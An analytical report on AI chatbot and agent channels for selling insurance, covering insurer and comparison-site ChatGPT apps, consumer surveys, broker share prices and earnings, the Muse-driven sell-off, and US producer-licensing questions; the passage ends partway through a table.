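The Google users have to open the website to learn about the policy. Most of the ChatGPT users learn enough from the conversation to lose interest, and only the keenest quarter open the website. The conversion rate for visits from ChatGPT is four times as high, but the insurer sells no more policies than it does through Google.

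Raphaël Vullierme, whose company WaniWani built the technology for Tuio's app, described much the same behaviour at the conference. He said that people who arrive from ChatGPT have already done "a much deeper analysis" and are surer of what they want. Vullierme concludes that customers now make their decision inside the chatbot. He may be right, but that would not necessarily mean they buy more insurance. Also, people who start the app by typing Tuio's name have already shown an interest in the company. To measure any extra sales from the app, Tuio could offer it to a random half of interested users and compare how many in each half eventually buy a policy.

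It is also unclear how many of Tuio's AI customers used the app. When the app launched, WaniWani claimed that AI already generated around 20% of new business for digital insurers, according to Life Insurance International. If that was true of Tuio, the company might have won many of these customers without an app. But Vullierme says that ordinary web analytics miss much of the traffic AI generates. Someone who reads about Tuio in ChatGPT and then searches for its name on Google may count as a Google visitor, in which case 15% understates ChatGPT's influence.

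In late July the Spanish insurer Mapfre agreed to buy 38.9% of Tuio and said Tuio was now getting more than 20% of its new clients through AI assistants. That figure covers all assistants, while García's 15% covered only ChatGPT, so the share may not have grown. Tuio has more than 100,000 active customers. If, for illustration, it signed up 30,000 new customers a year, 20% would be 6,000 people. That would matter to a start-up but hardly to Mapfre, which had revenue of €34.5 billion in 2025.

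The investment is better evidence than a conference speech because Mapfre is risking its own money and presumably saw Tuio's private figures first. But Carrier Management notes that Mapfre did not disclose the price, and Mapfre was also buying technology it hopes to use in Latin America and elsewhere in Europe.

### Later apps from insurers and comparison sites

Many insurers and comparison sites have launched ChatGPT apps since Insurify and Tuio did. The table leaves out the Experian, Simply Business and APRIL apps described earlier.

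| Company | Launch in ChatGPT | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| MoneySuperMarket, British comparison site | 20 February 2026 | Car, with home and pet added later |
| Aviva, British insurer | Announced in March, since launched | Home |
| Go.Compare, British comparison site | By mid-May | Car, van and home |
| Liberty Mutual, American insurer | 28 May | Car, in seven states at first |
| Plymouth Rock, American insurer | By early August | Home, in north-eastern states |

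MoneySuperMarket's ChatGPT app searches more than 150 providers, including some that sell bank accounts and broadband (Maatouk, 2026, *MoneySuperMarket launches ChatGPT app*). Existing customers can connect their accounts and get a car quote without entering their details again. They can now also rerun home and pet quotes, according to FinTech Global's *MoneySuperMarket adds capabilities to ChatGPT insurance app*. But in June, MoneySuperMarket still sent users to its own website or app to buy (MoneySuperMarket, 2026).

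Aviva's app asks for a name, an address and a few other details, then gives a quote for one home policy that Aviva sells only directly. Customers choose any extras and pay on Aviva's website. Owen Morris, who runs Aviva's British personal lines business, said in Insurance Post's *Aviva to launch first UK ChatGPT insurance app* that the company would study how customers used the app before extending it to other products. Go.Compare's app lets users compare prices without leaving the chat, according to FF News's *Go.Compare Launches ChatGPT App to Help Consumers Find a Great Deal* (2026).

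Liberty Mutual, the seventh-largest car insurer in the United States, promises a quote in minutes through its ChatGPT app (*App in ChatGPT allows users to get an accurate auto insurance quote*, 2026). Plymouth Rock calls itself the first American insurer to offer home insurance directly through ChatGPT. Evident, which tracks companies' use of AI, still describes the channel as unproven in a report cited by Insurance Journal (*Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes*, 2026).

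These companies have mostly publicised their launches rather than their sales. Insurance revenue at Mony, MoneySuperMarket's owner, rose 4% to £122.1 million in the first half of 2026, according to Sharecast's *Mony reports improved revenue and earnings, shares slide* (2026). The figure shows no sign of the loss of customers to ChatGPT that investors had feared in February, but 4% growth is too ordinary to show that the app brought in much business.

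More than 100 insurance apps were waiting to join ChatGPT's directory when Deloitte published *Rethinking insurance distribution in personal lines for the AI-empowered consumer*. Deloitte described the existing apps as "converse here, transact elsewhere" and thought they were still too clunky to draw customers away from comparison sites. Companies may join mainly to learn how customers behave, or because their rivals have joined, so the number waiting is weak evidence of customer demand.

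### What shoppers use AI for

Surveys can measure chatbot use across the whole market, although many don't separate research from buying. The most detailed is JD Power's *AI Begins to Wield Significant Influence on Consumers' Auto and Home Insurance* (2026). In June and July the American research firm collected 8,352 customer evaluations covering 24 insurance brands and eight outside AI tools. It found that 29% of car and home insurance customers had used AI to research cover, manage a policy, prepare a claim or shop. Of those who used it to shop, 42% said they bought a policy as a result.

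The 42% figure covers only people who shopped with AI, so it is not the share of all shoppers who bought insurance from a chatbot. It includes people who used AI tools on insurers' own websites, which were used for quotes slightly more often than outside tools. It would also include a driver who compared policies in ChatGPT and then rang an agent. Some of these people would have bought a policy anyway, since they were already shopping for one.

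JD Power's figures on the use of AI to research insurance are hard to reconcile. In an early look at the same study, JD Power (2026) reports that two thirds of consumers use AI when researching insurance, and that 32% had not used AI tools to research insurance for personal needs in the past six months. But according to the August release, 71% of customers do not use AI for research. The most likely explanation is that the early figures cover only people who had used AI for some insurance task.

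If so, about one in ten of all customers (33% of 29%) had researched insurance with an outside tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini. About 6% had used one to get a quote. These are rough estimates, but they are much lower than the headline figure of two thirds.

Only 19% of people who researched cover with AI followed its guidance exactly, while 49% followed some of it and 26% considered it but decided differently. But 37% changed their policy as a result, so chatbots can affect which insurer people choose without selling policies themselves.

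A separate JD Power study of car insurance found that 32% of shoppers used AI and that these shoppers were more than 1.3 times as likely as others to switch insurer, according to CarPro. AI may have helped them find a better deal, but people already determined to leave their insurer probably do more research of every kind, including with chatbots.

If chatbots were making Americans shop around much more, as in J.P. Morgan's bear case, national shopping rates should eventually rise. JD Power puts the shopping rate for car insurance at 12.6% in the second quarter of 2026, down one percentage point from the first quarter and 0.4 points from a year earlier. The share who switched insurer rose slightly, to 4.5%. But smaller price increases give drivers less reason to shop, which could hide a modest effect from AI.

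Surveys of what people prefer are less informative than surveys of what they have done. GlobalData found in 2025 that 42% of consumers in Britain would be comfortable getting an insurance quote from an AI chatbot and 33.6% would not, according to Life Insurance International, but people who are comfortable getting a quote this way may not buy a policy this way. In a 2025 Insurify survey reported by Carrier Management, 53% of American drivers thought a human agent would give more credible advice than AI, while 16% chose an AI assistant and 31% a mix of the two. This result is more believable because Insurify had little reason to want it.

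Surveys by the agents' side of the industry show a stronger preference for agents. IA Magazine reports in *Insurance Consumers Divided Over AI Use, Want Agent Involvement* that 85% of policyholders preferred to search for insurance with an agent's help. Vertafore, which sells software to agents, ran the survey for a study of what clients expect from independent agents, and people who already have an agent are more likely to want one.

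The Big "I", the trade body for American independent agents, published its own survey in September, as *Humans Still Matter to Insurance Consumers, Says Big 'I' Survey* (Hemenway, 2026) reports. Only 6% of respondents would rely on AI alone in a crisis such as an accident, a storm or a large claim, according to the Big "I"'s *Keeping a Human in the Loop Remains Crucial to Insurance Buyers*. But respondents named comparing quotes, the part of the sale that Insurify's app handles, as one of the tasks where AI was most useful.

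### What small business owners use AI for

Small-business owners, who matter more to the big brokers than motorists do, also seem to use chatbots mainly for research. In April and May 2026, the online insurer Next Insurance, now called ERGO NEXT, surveyed 501 owners who had started their businesses within the past five years. The company reports that 36% had used AI to research cover, and KEYT, a local American news outlet that carried the results, reports that 31% had consulted an agent.

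Among owners who had used AI for insurance advice, 94% trusted it at least as much as other sources. If they were the same 36%, this result comes from only about 180 people and would leave out most owners who distrust AI. New firms also tend to be smaller than a large broker's typical client. Next Insurance would like owners to feel they can manage without an agent.

Conning, an investment manager that also researches the insurance industry, was more cautious in October. Its analyst thought the simplest small commercial accounts could be vulnerable to AI shopping agents, but business owners were proving "surprisingly reluctant to give up human advice" (Snape, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming for personal lines. Is small commercial next?*). Both findings can be true, because an owner can trust a chatbot to explain liability insurance and still want a person to confirm the choice.

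Jeff Kroeger of Insureon, an online agency for small businesses, described something similar in early December. In *Small business insurance buyers now arrive pre-briefed by AI chatbots* (Davis, 2026), he discusses how customers who come from AI are changing agents' work and buyers' expectations of agents. These customers still reach an agent. The agent may spend less time explaining the basics, but a well-informed customer may also question the price or commission more closely.

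### Earlier changes in how people buy insurance

Americans have been able to buy car insurance online since the 1990s, and the shift to doing so has been large but slow. About 48% of new car policies are now bought digitally, up from 36% five years earlier, according to JD Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026). The survey covered 12,437 people who had recently asked a competing insurer for a quote. It ended in January 2026, so Insurify's app did not contribute to the increase.

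Home insurance has changed much less. Meyer Shields estimates that less than a tenth of it is sold directly. He told Divine that even direct online car insurance still has only three main sellers, Progressive, GEICO and Allstate. Ross reports that in March 2026 Progressive overtook State Farm, which had been the largest private car insurer since 1942, but Progressive still sells many of its policies through independent agents. If chatbot sales follow this pattern, they will grow first in car insurance, over many years, and agents will keep a large share of the market.

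Forecasts about how small businesses would buy insurance have been premature before. In 2016 the consultancy McKinsey expected insurers with their own exclusive agents to gain an advantage over those that relied on independent agents, as more owners became comfortable buying online, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Nine years later, independent agents and brokers still wrote nearly nine tenths of American commercial premiums. That figure includes large companies, so some of the smallest firms may have changed how they buy, but online buying clearly did not transform the market as a whole.

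Change came faster in Britain, where Confused.com began comparing car insurance prices in 2002 and comparison sites became a standard way to find a policy within about a decade. According to Insurance Business's *MoneySuperMarket brings AI-powered comparison to ChatGPT*, brokers saw these sites as a threat. Much of the search for personal insurance did move to the sites, but large companies kept their brokers.

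The British example suggests that AI could change car and home insurance within a few years while leaving commercial broking mostly intact. It also suggests that one middleman may replace another. Deloitte points out that customers pay for comparison sites through their premiums, and expects AI intermediaries to shift these costs rather than remove them.

Google's car insurance comparison service is the closest precedent for comparing insurance in ChatGPT, because Google also started with an enormous audience. It launched the service in Britain in 2012 and brought it to California as Google Compare in March 2015, then closed both in 2016 after disappointing results. Several of the largest American car insurers never joined, so drivers could not see the whole market. Insurers also paid Google a great deal for search advertisements, which gave it a reason not to compete too hard with them.

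ChatGPT has one advantage over Google Compare because insurers and comparison sites are building the apps themselves. But Aviva's app shows only Aviva's price, and Insurify's plugin cannot compare insurers that don't supply it with quotes. The gaps that weakened Google Compare could therefore recur across many separate apps.

AI can also fill in the forms and compare policy wordings for the customer, which none of the earlier methods could do. Deloitte notes that AI agents can already use insurers' websites whether or not the insurers want them to, although websites can try to block them, as Insurify has done with Meta's agent. An agent that checked prices before every renewal would reach people who never shop around, whereas Google and the comparison sites could help only people who decided to search.

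Vullierme expects the biggest change in countries without strong comparison sites, where he thinks AI could become the largest channel for insurers that sell directly. If he is right, chatbot sales should grow faster in Spain than in Britain, where drivers can already compare many insurers in a few minutes.

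## What happened to broker shares and earnings afterwards?

By early November 2026, shares in Marsh and WTW were close to their prices before the sell-off, but the S&P 500 had gained about 11% in the meantime. The brokers' revenue kept growing. Brown & Brown, the weakest of the five, suffered from falling premium rates, but its results show no sign of clients leaving for AI. In September another AI product frightened investors, who that time sold shares in wealth managers, banks and insurers.

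### Share prices from April to November

According to Divine, the five large brokers and Ryan Specialty all closed on 17 April below their prices of 6 February, the last trading day before the sell-off, although the S&P 500 had risen 2.8%. WTW was back above its 6 February price by 30 July, when its shares jumped 6.4% to $336.05, according to FinancialContent's *Willis Towers Watson Public Limited Company* (2026). The company's second-quarter results, published in July, may explain the jump. Intelligent Insurer's *WTW maintains 5% organic revenue growth in second quarter* reports that growth held steady. But by mid-August WTW had gained less than 2% since February, while the S&P 500 had gained about 12%.

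The table compares three of the brokers with the index in the autumn. The last column shows how far each share fell behind the index on 9 February alone.

| Broker | 6 February | Autumn price | Change | S&P 500 | Relative to S&P 500 | Relative change on 9 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | $185.0 | $188.50 (about 20 October) | +1.9% | +11.2% | −8.4% | −8.0% |
| WTW | $330.0 | $325.71 (about 2 November) | −1.3% | +10.9% | −11.0% | −12.5% |
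| Brown & Brown | $73.8 | $65.88 (about 29 October) | −10.7% | +10.9% | −19.5% | −7.4% |

The autumn prices come from InTickers' *Willis Towers Watson Public Limited Company (WTW) Stock Analysis* and its reports on Marsh and Brown & Brown. The index levels, from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marsh Q3 2026* (2026) and *Brown & Brown Q3 2026* (2026), are a few days older than the share prices. None of the figures includes dividends. The relative change is:

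relative change = (1 + change in share price) / (1 + change in index) − 1

WTW's return relative to the index was 0.987 / 1.109 − 1, or −11.0%, so an investor who sold WTW on 6 February and bought the index would still have been well ahead in November. Marsh and WTW had mostly kept pace with the market since the evening of 9 February, but had not recovered what they lost against it that day.

This comparison slightly understates WTW's performance, because its shares usually move less than the market. With the beta of 0.41 used earlier, a market gain of 10.9% would normally lift WTW by about 4.5%. It instead lost 1.3%, a shortfall of about six percentage points, compared with 12 on the day of the sell-off. By that measure, WTW had recovered about half of its loss.

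WTW also had trouble unrelated to chatbots. The summary of *WTW's broking arm recovers to 5% organic growth after Q1 stumble* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a first quarter that "wiped 12% off WTW's share price". This may refer to the sell-off on 9 February, which was in that quarter. If it means a separate drop after the first-quarter results, one weak quarter in broking cost WTW's shareholders about as much as the AI scare did.

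Brown & Brown's shares have done much worse since February than on the day of the sell-off. They fell 4.9% to $67.25 on 27 October, after the company's third-quarter results, according to StockStory's *Why Brown & Brown (BRO) stock is trading lower today* (2026). Earlier that month, an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer had recommended the shares, partly because they were cheap. They cost about 11.3 times the earnings the analyst expected for 2028, against a long-term average of 21.6 times earnings. This comparison exaggerates the discount if the average uses nearer-term earnings, since 2028 profits should be higher than this year's. But investors were clearly paying much less than usual for the company's future profits.

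### Organic growth and margins

Four of the five brokers grew about as fast in the third quarter of 2026 as they had a year earlier, before the sell-off.

| Organic growth | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aon | 7% | 6% |
| Marsh | 4% | 5% |
| Gallagher | 4.8% | 5% |
| WTW, risk and broking only | 6% | 5% |
| Brown & Brown | 3.5% | 1.2% |

Aon remained the fastest-growing of the five, with organic revenue growth of 6% in the third quarter, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Aon posts 'strong' 6% organic revenue growth in Q3*. Marsh grew 4% in the first quarter of 2026 and 5% in the third. WTW's broking business slowed in the first quarter and then recovered, though not to the 6% reported a year earlier (Gallin, 2025, *WTW reports 5% organic revenue growth to $2.3bn for Q3'25*).

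Brown & Brown's 1.2% organic growth was slower than in the previous year but faster than in the previous six months. Its organic growth over the first nine months of 2026 was only 0.3%, according to *Brown & Brown Revenue Rises 7.4% as Organic Revenue Grows 1.2%* (EconoTimes, 2026), so organic revenue was roughly flat in the first half. Total revenue rose 23.4% over the same nine months because of acquisitions. Acquisitions also drove growth at Baldwin, a smaller American broker. Its revenue rose 31%, mostly because it had bought CAC, while its organic growth slipped to 3% over nine months, according to *Baldwin posts 31% revenue growth but organic rate slips to 3%* (Rosanes, 2026).

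Profit margins widened at Gallagher but narrowed at Marsh. Gallagher's revenue rose 18% and its adjusted EBITDAC, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some acquisition costs, rose 25%, so its margin widened by about two percentage points. The increase was Gallagher's 26th consecutive quarterly gain of 10% or more (Recamara, 2026, *Gallagher posts 5% organic growth as Brown & Brown slows*). Marsh's adjusted operating income rose 6% while its revenue rose 8%, so its margin fell slightly to about 22%. That figure excludes $144 million of legal costs related to Greensill, a finance company that collapsed in 2021.

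Brown & Brown's adjusted EBITDAC margin fell from 36.6% to 34.6%. 24/7 Wall St. attributes this to the cost of absorbing Accession, a large competitor that Brown & Brown bought in 2025, and its staff. Brown & Brown's investment and other income also fell, from $56 million to $25 million. Almost all such income is profit, so with the missing $31 million, EBITDAC would have been $628 million instead of $597 million and revenue $1,756 million instead of $1,725 million, giving a margin of 35.8%. Lower investment income explains more than half of the two-point fall, and neither cause is related to AI.

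### Falling premium rates or lost clients?

A broker's organic growth can slow because insurers charge less or because clients leave. Roughly, for commission income:

organic growth = change in premium rates + growth in what clients insure + clients won − clients lost

American commercial premiums fell by an average of 1.2% in the first quarter of 2026, ending 33 consecutive quarters of increases, according to figures from the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers in *The US insurance market just split in two* (Sellers, 2026). At that rate of decline, a broker that grew 5% must have gained about six points from the other three terms together. It could have lost some clients to AI, but new clients or growth at the clients it kept would have had to make up for the loss.

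Rates fell mainly because insurers were earning good profits. Natural disasters cost insurers in the United States about $36 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with more than $40 billion in the same period of each of the previous three years. Insurers with spare capital competed especially for property business. But commercial vehicle rates rose by about 5.8% a year because of expensive court verdicts, so a broker's growth depended heavily on what its clients were insuring.

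Brown & Brown was exposed to falling property insurance rates. Chief executive Powell Brown told investors in October that rates for excess-and-surplus property, meaning buildings that ordinary insurers tend to refuse, had fallen by 15% to 35% in the quarter. If such cover brought in a tenth of the firm's revenue, all of it as commission, a 25% fall in rates would reduce organic growth by 2.5 percentage points even if the firm kept every client. Its growth slowed by 2.3 points over the year. The real share of revenue may be smaller, and property rates were already falling in 2025, so the example shows only that lower rates could cause a slowdown of this size by themselves. Recamara (2026), in *Brown & Brown organic growth recovers to 1.2%*, also blames softer rates.

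Marsh is a better test because some of its clients are more likely than others to switch to AI. Its reinsurance revenue fell 6% in the third quarter, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh posts 5% underlying growth as reinsurance revenue falls*. Reinsurance clients are insurance companies arranging complicated cover, so they are among the least likely to switch to a chatbot. Marsh Risk, which has smaller and simpler clients as well as large ones, increased its revenue by 10%, though this includes acquisitions and currency movements. If AI were taking significant business from Marsh, Marsh Risk should have done worse than the reinsurance business. Insurance Business' *Marsh revenue rises 8% as consulting growth offsets reinsurance decline* (2026) mentions softer pricing in both businesses.

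The timing also points to premium rates. Marsh's underlying growth slowed from 7% in 2024 to 4% in each of the first three quarters of 2025, months before the Insurify app existed. According to *Marsh sales growth 'solid and expected'*, chief executive John Doyle blamed the slowdown on lower interest income on clients' money, falling insurance prices and economic uncertainty. Brown & Brown's organic revenue was already shrinking at the end of 2025. Both firms have done somewhat better since.

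Nine months of results are still little evidence of how brokers will do in the 2030s. Third-quarter growth at four of the five brokers was within the 1% to 5% range that Bank of America's analysts had forecast if AI disrupted broking, and Aon's was just above it. Falling rates were enough to produce such figures without AI, so the results don't show whether the forecast is right.

Powell Brown expects rates for property exposed to catastrophes to fall by another 10% to 20% in 2027, probably closer to 20%. Wolfe Research's Tracy Dolin-Benguigui told Divine that brokers benefit in one way, because insurers depend more on them to bring in business when competition increases.

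### What the brokers told investors about AI

Marsh has been the most specific about savings since the sell-off. In 2025 it started a cost-cutting programme called Thrive, which aimed to save $400 million. In October it raised the target to $600 million, according to StockStory's *Why Marsh (MRSH) Stock Is Trading Up Today* (2026). The extra savings come from technology and from moving client onboarding, data entry and similar work into shared centres. Marsh expects to spend about $750 million to achieve them and to complete most of the changes by the end of 2028.

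The full $600 million is about 2.2% of Marsh's 2025 revenue, so it could raise the profit margin by roughly two percentage points. But Marsh plans to spend the additional $200 million on more salespeople and consultants, new products, marketing and technology. Shareholders would then benefit only if the new staff bring in enough business.

As part of the plan, Marsh is shrinking its middle and back offices, where staff process documents and support the people who deal with clients. In *Marsh looking to cut even more costs* (Sellers, 2026), executives talk of beginning to "harvest some attrition", which presumably means leaving posts empty when people resign. Gallagher also plans to rely on staff turnover.

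Doyle told investors that Marsh already uses AI in its client work, operations and employees' daily tasks. It also sells products built with AI and advises companies on their own AI projects. Despite the worries in February about brokers' consulting work, Marsh's management consulting revenue rose 14% in the third quarter. This is evidence against an immediate decline, though revenue could still fall later.

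AI has also created things to insure. Marsh set up a group to advise clients on building data centres, some of which cost tens of billions of dollars. Insurers have to decide how quickly the expensive chips in them lose value, and how to share the risk of so much property on one site. The private credit funds that often finance these projects may also need their own policies. This work is much more like arranging the manufacturer's property programme than selling a car policy, and it requires many insurers.

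Marsh also bought back $2 billion of its own shares in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter it paid $500 million for about 2.7 million shares, or roughly $185 each, which was their price before the sell-off. Buybacks spread profit over fewer shares, which is probably one reason adjusted earnings per share rose 10% while adjusted operating income rose only 6%. Marsh's shares gained 4.5% on the day of the results.

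Smaller firms are under more pressure to automate. Sanjose (2026), in *A productivity gap is splitting the US brokerage market*, says back-office automation is what most clearly separates agencies that grow from those that stagnate. Automation may well help agencies grow, but growing agencies also have more money to spend on it, so growth probably explains some of the difference in automation.

### Meta's Muse and the falls of 22 September

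On 8 September Meta, the owner of Facebook, released an AI agent called Muse. It carries out online tasks for its user by connecting to services such as Gmail and the restaurant-booking site OpenTable. Meta also partnered with PayPal and with Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts. People downloaded Muse more than 902,000 times in its first six days, according to the Chinese journalist 鲍 (Bao), in *Agent"重塑"服务业！Muse重燃"恐慌"，金融股"躺枪"*, and it soon overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app.

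On Tuesday 22 September, two weeks after the launch, financial shares fell while the S&P 500 ended the day almost unchanged. The figures below are closing changes, except those for Allstate and Progressive, which are from the afternoon.

| Share or index | Change on 22 September |
|---|---|
| Charles Schwab | −6.1% |
| Allstate | −5.7% |
| Ameriprise | −4.4% |
| Wells Fargo | −3.9% |
| JPMorgan Chase | −3.4% |
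| S&P 500 bank index | −3% |
| Progressive | −2.6% |
| Goldman Sachs "consumer inertia" basket | −2.6% |
| S&P 500 financial index | −2% |

Goldman's basket is a group of companies that profit because customers rarely get round to switching. Besides Allstate and Progressive, it includes the phone companies AT&T and T-Mobile, the streaming service Netflix, and the travel sites Expedia and Booking. The basket had its worst day in nearly six months and lost more than 7% over six trading sessions. Goldman's traders expected AI agents to hurt insurance, telecoms and utilities first, because these businesses send regular bills, sell extras and charge prices that customers can negotiate.

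Schwab also depends on inertia, because its clients leave cash in their accounts and it earns more on that cash than it pays them. Devin Ryan of Citizens suggested that an agent working around the clock could keep moving the cash to wherever it earned most. Because billions of people already use Meta's apps, analysts also thought Muse could spread faster than Altruist's tax tool, which had set off the fall in wealth managers' shares in February. Altruist's product had not alarmed everyone in the industry, and in August the fund manager Vanguard said it was buying the company for $4 billion, according to Kelly.

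Not all investors saw the threat as immediate. Rhys Williams, a strategist at the investment firm Wayve, said Muse was clearly negative for companies that depend on inertia, but still something of a novelty. He expected everyone to be using agents in two years. Macrae Sykes of Gabelli Funds told Reuters the day's selling was a "sell-without-regard reaction".

### Interest rates, delayed listings and storms

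Besides Muse, financial companies had bad news from the bond market that week. Banks borrow money for short periods, largely from depositors, and lend it for longer ones, so they earn more when long-term interest rates are well above short-term rates. The gap between yields on two-year and ten-year US government bonds shrank from 0.555 percentage points on 18 August to 0.179 points on 22 September, the smallest since March 2025, as traders bet that the Federal Reserve would raise short-term rates.

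Banks also earn fees when companies first sell shares to the public. On 21 September, The New York Times reported delays to listings connected with AI data centres. SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, had postponed its share sale, and the nuclear company Holtec had suspended its own the week before. Wells Fargo's finance director expected growth in lending and other core business to slow in the second half of the year.

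These reasons could explain most of the fall in bank shares even if Muse had no effect. They explain much less about Netflix, T-Mobile and Booking, which neither lend money nor arrange share sales. The six-session losses in Goldman's basket, which began about a week after Muse's launch, are better evidence that investors were worried about AI agents.

Catastrophe claims may also have contributed to the fall in insurers' shares. Allstate had announced the week before that storms and other catastrophes had cost it an estimated $748 million before tax in August. A single wind and hail storm caused about half of this, and the total for July and August was $1.43 billion. StockStory's *Primerica, Progressive, Allstate, and Trupanion Shares Are Falling* (2026) attributes that Tuesday's share price falls to such claims and doesn't mention AI.

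Storm losses probably explain part of Allstate's decline over the previous weeks. At $229.33, its shares were 16.6% below their August high, and about 12 points of that had come before Tuesday. But the storm figures were already several days old by then, which makes them a weaker explanation for Tuesday's fall. StockStory's explanation also doesn't fit two other companies on its list well. Trupanion, which was down 5%, insures pets, and Primerica, which was down 2.8%, sells life insurance, so neither has much exposure to hail damage. Most likely, storms had made investors nervous about Allstate and fear of Muse added to the selling on Tuesday, but it isn't possible to separate the two effects from the share prices.

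### From brokers to insurers

Insurance brokers seem to have avoided the worst of the September selling. Reuters, Kelly and Bao name banks, wealth managers and insurers among the day's losers, but no insurance brokers. All five large brokers belong to the S&P 500, so a repeat of WTW's 12% fall would have been twice Schwab's loss and hard to miss. Their shares may still have fallen by a few per cent.

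The position was almost reversed on 9 February, when the five brokers lost 8.9% as a group and Progressive lost 0.4%. Investors then feared that software would replace brokers, in which case insurers could hope to keep the commission. By September they feared a software agent that would check every renewal and move the customer to a cheaper insurer, which would threaten the insurer's profit whether or not a broker made the original sale.

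The reason lies in what it costs to win a customer. In this invented example, a car insurer spends $300 on advertising and sales to attract each new driver, then makes a profit of $100 a year for as long as the driver stays:

| Average stay | Customers leaving each year | Total yearly profit | Cost of winning the customer | Profit over the whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | About 17% | $600 | $300 | $300 |
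| 4 years | 25% | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| 3 years | About 33% | $300 | $300 | $0 |

If the share of customers leaving each year rose from 17% to 25%, insurers would lose two thirds of their profit on each driver. They might respond by advertising less or by raising prices for new customers. An insurer with low costs could gain, because agents would send it drivers from more expensive rivals. This might partly explain why shares in Progressive, which has grown by charging low prices, fell less than Allstate's, although Allstate's storm losses may also be a reason.

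The shares investors sold in September matched the product better than those they sold in February. Insurify and Muse both serve consumers, but the heaviest losses in February included those of brokers that work mainly for businesses. In September investors sold shares in companies with millions of individual customers. They may have become more selective, or they may have seen less reason to sell brokers' shares because the prices already reflected months of worry about AI.

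Muse had not yet had time to change how people buy insurance, but there may be earlier signs of the behaviour that investors fear. Raphaël Vullierme of WaniWani told Divine in the spring that AI agents might already be ringing insurers' call centres without the staff noticing. If so, insurers would pay to produce more quotes for each policy they sold, and AI shopping would raise their costs before they lost any customers.

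## What limits the sale of insurance by AI?

An AI system cannot hold a licence to sell insurance in the United States, so a licensed company has to be responsible for the sale. AI agents that shop for their users also need access to prices, and the companies that hold those prices can refuse it. Insurify blocked Meta's agent Muse on 23 September 2026, about two weeks after Muse launched.

### Who needs a licence?

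Congress left the regulation of insurance largely to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, so each state issues its own licences. Their licensing laws are similar because states base them on the *Producer Licensing Model Act* (2005), a template from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), to which all the state regulators belong. The template calls agents and brokers "producers" and requires a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance.

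Selling means exchanging an insurance contract for money on an insurer's behalf. Soliciting means trying to sell insurance, or urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. Negotiating means discussing the terms of a particular contract with a buyer, or advising the buyer about them, but only if the person doing so also sells insurance or obtains it for buyers.

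A producer licensed in one state can get a licence in another by applying and paying a fee, without taking a second exam, as long as the two states treat each other's residents equally. This makes it practical for a company like Insurify to hold licences in every state, but it still has to follow each state's rules.

Under the model act, if a company insures property in several states under one policy, its broker generally needs a licence only in the state where the company has its main place of business. State-by-state licensing may therefore be less of an obstacle to selling commercial cover with AI than to selling car insurance.

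### A perfect score on the licensing exam

Snejina Zacharia told Insurance Journal in March that Insurify's technology had scored 100% on the insurance licensing exam, but that the company was not using this because it would need regulators' approval.

Besides passing the exam, an individual applicant under the model act must be at least 18, pay the fees and have no disqualifying misconduct. Some states also require a course. Licences under the act go to individuals and business entities, not to software.

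A firm can hold a licence if it names a licensed producer responsible for its compliance with the law. Insurify already has licences as a firm, so the open question is how much of a licensed employee's work its software may do. Another company, Fletch, has announced that an AI agent bought a policy through its system under the supervision of Fletch's own licensed agency. Fletch calls this the first such purchase outside a test. The purchase suggests that existing rules can accommodate an AI seller if a licensed firm takes responsibility, but one carefully controlled sale is limited evidence.

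Regulators do not seem to be in a hurry to license AI itself. According to NAIC's *Producer Licensing (D) Task Force* (2026), the priorities its licensing group discussed in February included the treatment of applicants with convictions, training courses and the security of remote exams. Exam security is more urgent now because human candidates could cheat with software that can answer every question.

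### When does an explanation become a sale?

Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot* describes an informal test by lawyers at the firm. They told a popular chatbot that they lived in Austin, worked from home and drove a 2021 BMW X3, then asked what car insurance they should get. The chatbot gave average prices, named several cheap insurers and recommended getting quotes through a comparison site. The lawyers considered this similar to the advice that Forbes or the personal finance site NerdWallet publishes without acting as an agent.

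The lawyers then asked the chatbot to act as their personal insurance agent and said they would rely on its advice. It called itself an insurance agent and recommended a named policy from one insurer, with specific coverage amounts and deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays). It estimated the premium at $75 to $110 a month and offered to help with the insurer's quote form. As far as the lawyers knew, the company behind the chatbot had no insurance licence. They thought an objective reader could conclude that the chatbot was trying to sell that insurer's policy.

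The definitions in the model act suggest where the line might fall:

| What the AI does | Would the company behind it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Explains what a deductible is | No |
| Lists insurers and their average prices | Probably not |
| Urges a driver to apply for car insurance from a named insurer | Possibly, because this resembles soliciting |
| Advises on a policy's terms and obtains the policy for the driver | Probably, because this resembles negotiating |
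| Sells the policy on an insurer's behalf | Yes |

The third case, in which an AI company only gives advice, is the hardest. The company is probably not negotiating, because it neither sells insurance nor obtains it for anyone. But the definition of soliciting does not require the adviser to sell or obtain insurance, or to receive a commission. The company could argue that its chatbot only answered a question, and that magazines also recommend named insurers. Husch Blackwell leaves open how regulators would treat such a conversation.

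An insurer does not need a producer's licence to sell its own policies, so Liberty Mutual's app raises fewer licensing questions than a general chatbot does. A business that uses software to buy its own cover also has a fairly strong case that the software needs no licence. The model act exempts a salaried employee who advises an employer on its insurance, provided the employee earns no commission and does not sell insurance. The exemption was written for people, but a pet food distributor's own AI purchasing agent does much the same work as such an employee.

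### Colorado's law and the NAIC's projects

Other rules govern how insurers use AI. Colorado's SB 21-169, signed in 2021, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate based on characteristics such as race, sex, religion or disability. The state's regulator first wrote detailed requirements for life insurers, then extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025.

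Divine argues that because of this law, an app offering quotes inside ChatGPT would have to meet a higher standard in Colorado than in most other states. This probably exaggerates the burden on a comparison app. Insurify passes on prices that insurers calculate, and the insurers have to check their pricing for discrimination wherever customers see the prices. The law would matter more if an insurer used AI to decide which people should see its offers.

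The NAIC has several AI projects under way, and none of them had produced a finished national standard by its August meeting.

| NAIC project | Purpose | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
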